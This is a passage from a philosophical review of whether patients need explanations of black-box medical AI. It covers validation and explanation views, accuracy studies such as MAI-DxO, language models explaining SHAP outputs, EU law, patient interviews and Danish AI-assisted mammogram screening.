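Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out the two main positions. The Explanation View is that a clinician may use a black-box output only if she has a post-hoc explanation of why the system produced it. The Validation View, which is close to London's, is that the system need only have passed the kind of tests required of drugs and medical devices. Holm defends the Explanation View, but only for decisions that clinician and patient should make together. For other decisions, validation may be enough.

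Holm's main illustration is Bjerring and Busch's case of a patient choosing a breast cancer treatment, so his agreement gives them little independent support. He also argues that no AI output can settle what a patient should do, because that depends partly on her values. This is true, but the results of a drug trial can't settle it either, so the point does not favour explanation over validation.

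Holm takes the weaknesses of post-hoc explanations seriously. A heat map shows which parts of a scan mattered to a network, but not which features of those parts it used, and a clinician is likely to assume that the network noticed whatever she would have noticed. Holm replies that a simplified model can still explain, as the ideal gas law does, but concedes that explanations of AI have yet to meet that standard.

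Kempt and colleagues would have most of the demand for explanation met outside the consultation. They distinguish "absolute" explainability, which treats explanation as necessary whatever the alternatives, from "relative" explainability, which compares AI with how doctors actually decide. They count Bjerring and Busch's paper as a defense of the absolute view, which is not quite fair, because the paper compares black-box systems with blood tests and drugs at some length. Kempt and colleagues propose that regulators certify a system's accuracy and reliability, and that patients receive the equivalent of a medicine's package insert. Doctors would still have to interpret the results for them. The insert could include the calibration figures, but it would not explain to Mary why her preferred treatment ranked so low.

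Gerdes also goes beyond validation, combining it with post-hoc explanations suited to the context. She rejects the assumption that a ready-made ranking of treatments undermines a patient's autonomy, because a ranking can spare the patient from taking in too much at once.

Muralidharan and colleagues want patients to see why a treatment fits their values, and think much of this debate is about the wrong kind of information. They imagine a patient, Hal, whose algorithm recommends palliative care partly because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. If Hal found this out, he might reject advice that was right for him. He would be better off hearing that chemotherapy causes nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite, because he loves food and would not accept these side effects for another six months of life.

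This works well when somebody can establish the relevant facts without the algorithm. The side effects of chemotherapy are well known, so Hal can ignore the badminton. But Mary's 92% has no independent support. If it turned out to depend on her holidays in Italy, she would have some reason to wonder whether it was true, and her values could not settle that question.

Chan concludes that physicians should avoid "straightforward" use of black-box AI, with two exceptions. They may use it as a "co-pilot" if they can confirm its suggestions independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. They may also use it, with consent, for patients so ill that they have little to lose. This would protect the conversation between doctor and patient, but it has a serious drawback. Mary's practitioner cannot confirm her score, and she is not yet ill, so he apparently should not use the network at all. She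 would then never hear about a danger that the network would have correctly identified. If the network's scores are well calibrated, keeping it out of her care seems unlikely to benefit her.

### Systems less accurate than doctors

In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (2023), Mainz, Munch and Bjerring argue that hospitals may sometimes have reason to use AI that is less accurate than a doctor, where accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Their two reasons are cost and speed, and they accept that other considerations can outweigh both.

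Money saved by using a cheaper system can improve health elsewhere. Mainz and colleagues cite a study of screening for diabetic eye disease in Singapore, which estimated that AI could save roughly $15 million a year by 2050. Because that study predicted no loss of accuracy, it doesn't show that the savings would justify any additional errors. Mainz and colleagues also accept limits on which harms the savings can justify. Many people think, for instance, that no number of relieved headaches could justify letting a few patients die.

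The argument from speed is more convincing. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, becomes about 8% more likely to kill with each hour that treatment is delayed. A system called Sepsis Watch can predict it a median of five hours before a patient shows clinical signs. In a hypothetical comparison, doctors assess 100 patients and get 90 right, while a faster system gets 80 right. The doctors miss five cases and find ten others too late, so 15 patients die. The system misses ten cases but finds the rest in time. Even if all ten die, the system saves five more lives than the doctors. It also raises more false alarms, but antibiotics and intravenous fluids carry little risk for an individual patient.

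This complicates a duty that Bjerring and Busch based on superior accuracy. The duty may still hold in the sepsis case, because five hours before the first signs the doctor has no comparable judgment of his own, so the system is the better source at that point even if he would be more accurate later. If a system's only advantage is that it is cheaper, his hospital may have a reason to use it, but the doctor remains the better source and has no duty to believe it over his own judgment.

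Mainz and colleagues discuss accuracy, not transparency, so they neither withdraw nor support the earlier argument about explanation. But a cheap system could also be a black box. A practitioner who used such a system could not explain its advice to Mary or tell her that it was more likely to be right than he was.

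## What experiments, surveys and clinical practice show

Bjerring and Busch had to assume that AI systems outperform practitioners, because the results they could cite did not show it. They also assumed that nobody can turn a black box's output into reasons a patient could use, and that patients need such reasons before they decide. The assumption about performance has become much easier to defend since 2020. The other two are harder to test, and little of the evidence comes from patients facing a choice like Mary's.

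### Accuracy on simulated patients

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft. Most medical AI systems take in a patient's symptoms, test results and scans all at once and return a diagnosis. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO works in steps, using a simulated panel of clinical experts. It selects which questions to ask about the patient's history and which tests to order, then revises its hypotheses as it goes and orders more tests if needed. The panel runs on a general-purpose language model, and Nori (2025) had already reported in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that the method improved results with models from six families.

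The hardest test used more than 300 unusual cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of them, and generalist physicians with reference materials found it in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians.

The first comparison favors the system because its physicians were generalists working alone. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle such difficult cases, and that the study included neither. The emergency cases are closer to what a generalist normally sees, and the system's lead on them is smaller but still large. A physician who always adopted the system's diagnosis would have made 20 errors in 100 cases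 instead of 53.

The figures are consistent with as many as 20 cases in 100 in which the physician was right and the system wrong. A physician who could recognise those cases would do better than the system alone, and knowing the system's reasons might help her recognise them.

Studies suggest that doctors find it difficult to judge when to follow an AI system and when to overrule it. Jensen and Bjerring cite a 2024 randomised trial in which ChatGPT alone diagnosed better than physicians, whether or not they had its help. On average, the physicians who had its help would have done better to accept its answers, as the duty Bjerring and Busch describe would have required. But Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, cites a study of mammogram reading in which incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists towards the wrong diagnosis, however experienced they were.

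EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that the company plans a hospital study. Cases chosen because they are puzzling nearly always involve an unusual disease, so they can't show how often the system would alarm people who have nothing seriously wrong. Case files also leave out patients' preferences, so they can't show when a patient would refuse a test or question whether a diagnosis is worth pursuing at all.

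Another study in *Science* went partly beyond simulation by including real cases from an emergency department. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, outperformed physicians on these cases and a range of other diagnostic tasks, according to epocrates' synopsis, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The synopsis still advises doctors to treat such models as a second opinion until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

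Both studies mainly concern diagnosis, where there is usually a right answer. In Mary's second case, the network ranks treatments, and the best treatment depends partly on what she wants. AI's record in recommending treatments is less encouraging. Jensen and Bjerring recall that a Danish trial of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, ended quickly after the system gave potentially dangerous advice. That was in 2017, and today's models are far more capable, but better diagnosis alone does not show that they give better advice about treatment.

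### Turning a network's output into an answer

MAI-DxO also differs from Mary's network in that it orders tests, which let the doctor check for the disease it proposes. If a test confirms the disease, she can show the patient the result, and it no longer matters much how the system came to propose it. The evidence for the diagnosis is then transparent, even though the underlying language model may be as opaque as any other deep network. This doesn't help with a prediction like Mary's 92%, since no test can confirm today that she will develop cancer later.

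Munch and Bjerring (2024), in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, describe how a language model could talk patients through the results of systems that produce only a score or a label. They address what they call the cost problem: even if a hospital has a technical explanation of an output, it needs expensive specialists to explain it in terms each patient can understand. They set aside the black-box problem itself.

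In their example, a hospital uses a black-box algorithm to decide whether tumours are malignant or benign, from features such as size, shape, density and the patient's history. The hospital then adds SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method of post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The shares add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and a baseline:

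prediction = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Each φ is the contribution of one input. Suppose the baseline risk of malignancy is 20%. Knowing only the tumour's size raises it to 50%, knowing only its density raises it to 30%, and knowing both raises it to 90%. SHAP averages each input's effect over the two possible orders of adding them. Size adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its contribution is 45. Density adds 10 or 40, so its contribution is 25. Together they account for the 70 points between 20% and 90%.

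The calculation is exact, but it can mislead. Alone, size would add 30 points and density 10. Knowing both adds another 30, which SHAP divides equally between them. A patient who hears that size contributed 45 points will not learn that a third of those points also depended on her tumour's density. Ankolekar makes the same complaint about input rankings in general, because they show which variables mattered but not how they interacted.

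Munch and Bjerring next propose training the language model. The hospital collects a varied set of cases, each with its inputs, its SHAP values and the algorithm's output. Medical experts write answers to questions that patients might ask about these cases, at different levels of difficulty. The model learns to produce such answers from the same information. A patient might then read that her tumour appears benign mainly because of its size and density, and that her family history played only a minor role. She could ask follow-up questions. As a proof of concept, Munch and Bjerring cite TalkToModel, an existing system that answers questions about a model's predictions in ordinary language, including how the predictions would change if the inputs did.

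A language model could tell Mary more than her practitioner can in the original example. If her score depended on 1,237 variables, the model could pick out the few that mattered most and explain what they mean. It could not explain why those variables are associated with cancer if nobody knows, or why hormone treatment ranked low if the data did not include the reason.

Munch and Bjerring think language models could help, but with serious ethical drawbacks. The first risk they discuss is unequal access, because patients have to put their questions into words and people of higher socioeconomic status tend to be better at this. A text-based system has only what the patient types, so it can't notice, as a doctor can, that a patient looks confused or frightened.

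Munch and Bjerring also worry that language models will fabricate explanations. A model's explanation might present a patient's disease as mainly genetic when his way of life is the main cause, and he would see no reason to change it. Doctors make mistakes too, but Munch and Bjerring think language models' errors are harder to anticipate. They suggest checking explanations against medical literature and reserving human review for the cases with the most at stake. Reviewing every life-altering decision, which would surely include Mary's, would bring back some of the burden that the model was supposed to remove.

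The third risk is to privacy, because a language model can leak confidential information from its training data, and malicious users can craft inputs that make it do so. Hospitals could limit who has access, or use training methods that make it harder to recover any one patient's data.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model could misinform Mary about her own case even if it never invented a medical fact. Its explanation is faithful only if the factors it names are the ones that produced the network's output. SHAP can fail to capture how the network works, and the language model can then misreport the SHAP results.

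The training method adds a difficulty that Munch and Bjerring do not discuss. An expert who sees that density had a high SHAP value will naturally explain why dense tumours are suspicious. That explanation may be medically sound, but the network may have relied on something else that correlates with density. A language model trained on such answers would learn to give the medical reason whether or not it explained the network's output.

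Ankolekar warns that post-hoc methods can produce plausible explanations that do not accurately reflect a model's internal logic. The commentary cites a 2024 study of GPT-4, a model several generations old, and does not measure how often this happens. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in the systems doctors use now. Researchers can test for it by changing an input that the explanation identifies as decisive and checking whether the output changes, or by adding an irrelevant cue and checking whether the explanation mentions it when it affects the output.

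An unfaithful explanation can still give a good reason that the doctor can check, such as the side effects of Hal's chemotherapy. Faithfulness matters more when nobody can check the conclusion independently, because the explanation is then the only clue to whether the model relied on something spurious.

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current methods would leave many reasonable questions unanswered even if they worked as intended. Patients often receive an explanation that has been simplified twice, first by the technical method and then by the professional who translates it. Ploug and Holm also say that most such explanations describe how a system classifies in general, not why it gave a particular result. That claim is too broad, because SHAP does score individual cases.

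Their stronger objection is that a typical classifier goes from data to a label without explicitly comparing alternative diagnoses. A doctor has usually considered what else would explain the symptoms, so she can say why she thinks the disease is X and not Y. The objection is weaker against a system like MAI-DxO, which works with competing hypotheses, provided that its account of how it chose between them is accurate.

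### What the law requires and what patients ask

European law gives patients some grounds to demand an explanation. The EU's AI Act requires those who use high-risk systems to give the people affected clear and meaningful explanations, and many medical systems will count as high-risk. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations phase in through 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation also offers safeguards, including meaningful information about the logic involved, but only for decisions based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar notes that a clinician normally makes the final decision, so the human oversight that protects patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation. The same problem would apply to all black-box medicine as Bjerring and Busch define it, because their definition keeps a practitioner in charge.

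Neither law defines an adequate explanation. Ankolekar proposes telling the patient what the system recommends and for which decision, how certain the recommendation is and what that means in practice, where the system is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Mary's practitioner could tell her all of this without understanding how the system works internally. If Ankolekar is right about what patients typically need, the third premise of Bjerring and Busch's argument is too demanding in many cases.

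Ploug and Holm's list of eleven questions that an ordinary patient might ask suggests the same. The questions include how good the AI is, who developed it and what the doctor thought of its advice. Ploug and Holm mark only four as straightforward requests for explanation, among them why the doctor thinks the patient has the disease and why she followed the AI. But they did not ask patients, and a patient may care more about one of those four than about the other seven.

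For *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues interviewed 21 outpatients at the University Hospital of Basel and 21 professionals who work on medical AI between March 2021 and May 2023. They used short imagined scenarios, including one in which an AI system supports a doctor's decisions. Many patients saw the technology as inevitable and too complex for them to influence. Some responded by relying on their doctors, and others treated AI as something to accept or reject as a whole.

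Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues worry that this makes patients passive. Bjerring and Busch have a similar fear, but the study does not confirm their explanation for it. These patients felt unable to take part because of what they believed about AI and about themselves. The researchers did not give them an unexplained recommendation about their own illness and observe what they did. The sample was also small, came from two hospital departments and included only people willing to talk. To test whether reasons make the difference, researchers would have to give some patients an explanation and others only the system's track record, then compare how well they understood their options and what they chose.

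More explanation would not necessarily help everyone. According to figures Ankolekar cites, 22% to 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding or using the health information they need. Research on medical decisions also suggests that too much technical detail can lead patients to defer to the doctor. A list of SHAP values does not help patients share in the decision if they give up halfway through it.

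Older interviews suggest that many patients want their doctor to understand the system even if they don't understand it themselves. Jensen and Bjerring cite a 2024 study of people at risk of sudden cardiac death, who stressed that clinicians should be able to understand AI outputs and judge their quality. Bjerring and Busch's black box would be a problem for these patients even if they never asked for an explanation, because their doctor could judge the system's track record but not its reasoning in their case.

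### AI as first reader in Danish breast cancer screening

Bjerring has studied an example of AI in routine use in Denmark. Danish women aged 50 to 69 can have regular mammograms (breast X-rays). Two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. If they disagree, the case goes to a consensus conference for a third reading. The readers look for abnormalities that need further examination, but do not diagnose cancer at this stage.

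The Capital Region of Denmark tested an AI system as first reader. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 and replaces the first radiologist when the score is 42 or lower, which counts as low risk. Its assessment has the same weight as a radiologist's. The human second reader doesn't see the assessment and cannot overrule it alone, because any disagreement goes to the conference.

Jensen and Bjerring compare this arrangement with three ideas they find throughout the ethics of medical AI: that AI should respect human autonomy, remain under meaningful human oversight and never have final authority. They argue that Danish screening challenges all three. The second reader has to live with the consequences of a judgment she cannot question, humans oversee the workflow but not the individual AI reading, and the AI helps decide which women are examined further.

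However, if the AI replaces a radiologist only when it rates a mammogram low risk, it and the remaining radiologist can disagree only when the radiologist sees something suspicious. The conference then decides. The AI can delay a recall or make one less likely, but it cannot clear a woman whom the radiologist wants to examine further.

The arrangement also differs from the deference Bjerring and Busch described, in which a practitioner knows the system's verdict and adopts it because the system is better than he is. The Danish radiologist reaches her own verdict without knowing the AI's, and the hospital combines the two. Jensen and Bjerring assume only that the AI is about as accurate as a radiologist, so the duty to follow a better source would not apply anyway.

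Jensen and Bjerring offer two explanations for why using AI to read mammograms seems acceptable in practice. The structural explanation is that Denmark has too few radiologists, some of whom read mammograms in their spare time, while referrals are rising. But the whole Danish health system is under pressure, and hospitals have not introduced similar AI systems in every area of care. Jensen and Bjerring therefore add an existential explanation, which is that waiting to learn whether one has cancer is frightening and a faster reading shortens the wait.

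The second explanation is plausible but less well supported. Jensen and Bjerring used policy documents, press reports and earlier research on how people experience cancer. They did not interview the women who attend screening, so their evidence shows that institutions accept the AI reader, but not that patients do. Screening may also have come first simply because hospitals produce mammograms in large numbers and in a standard format, which makes them well suited to AI. A faster result is also only partly a benefit if it is a false alarm.

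The study does not test the argument about Mary, because it concerns how much authority an AI system may have and mentions opacity only as one of the reasons others give for limiting that authority. A screening visit takes about five minutes and includes no consultation, so there is no shared decision for a black box to disrupt. Jensen and Bjerring warn against generalising from it. They contrast screening with the prevention of sudden cardiac death, where patients may have to decide whether to have a device implanted and want a physician to take responsibility and guide them through the uncertainty. Mary's choice of treatment is much more like that decision than like having a mammogram.
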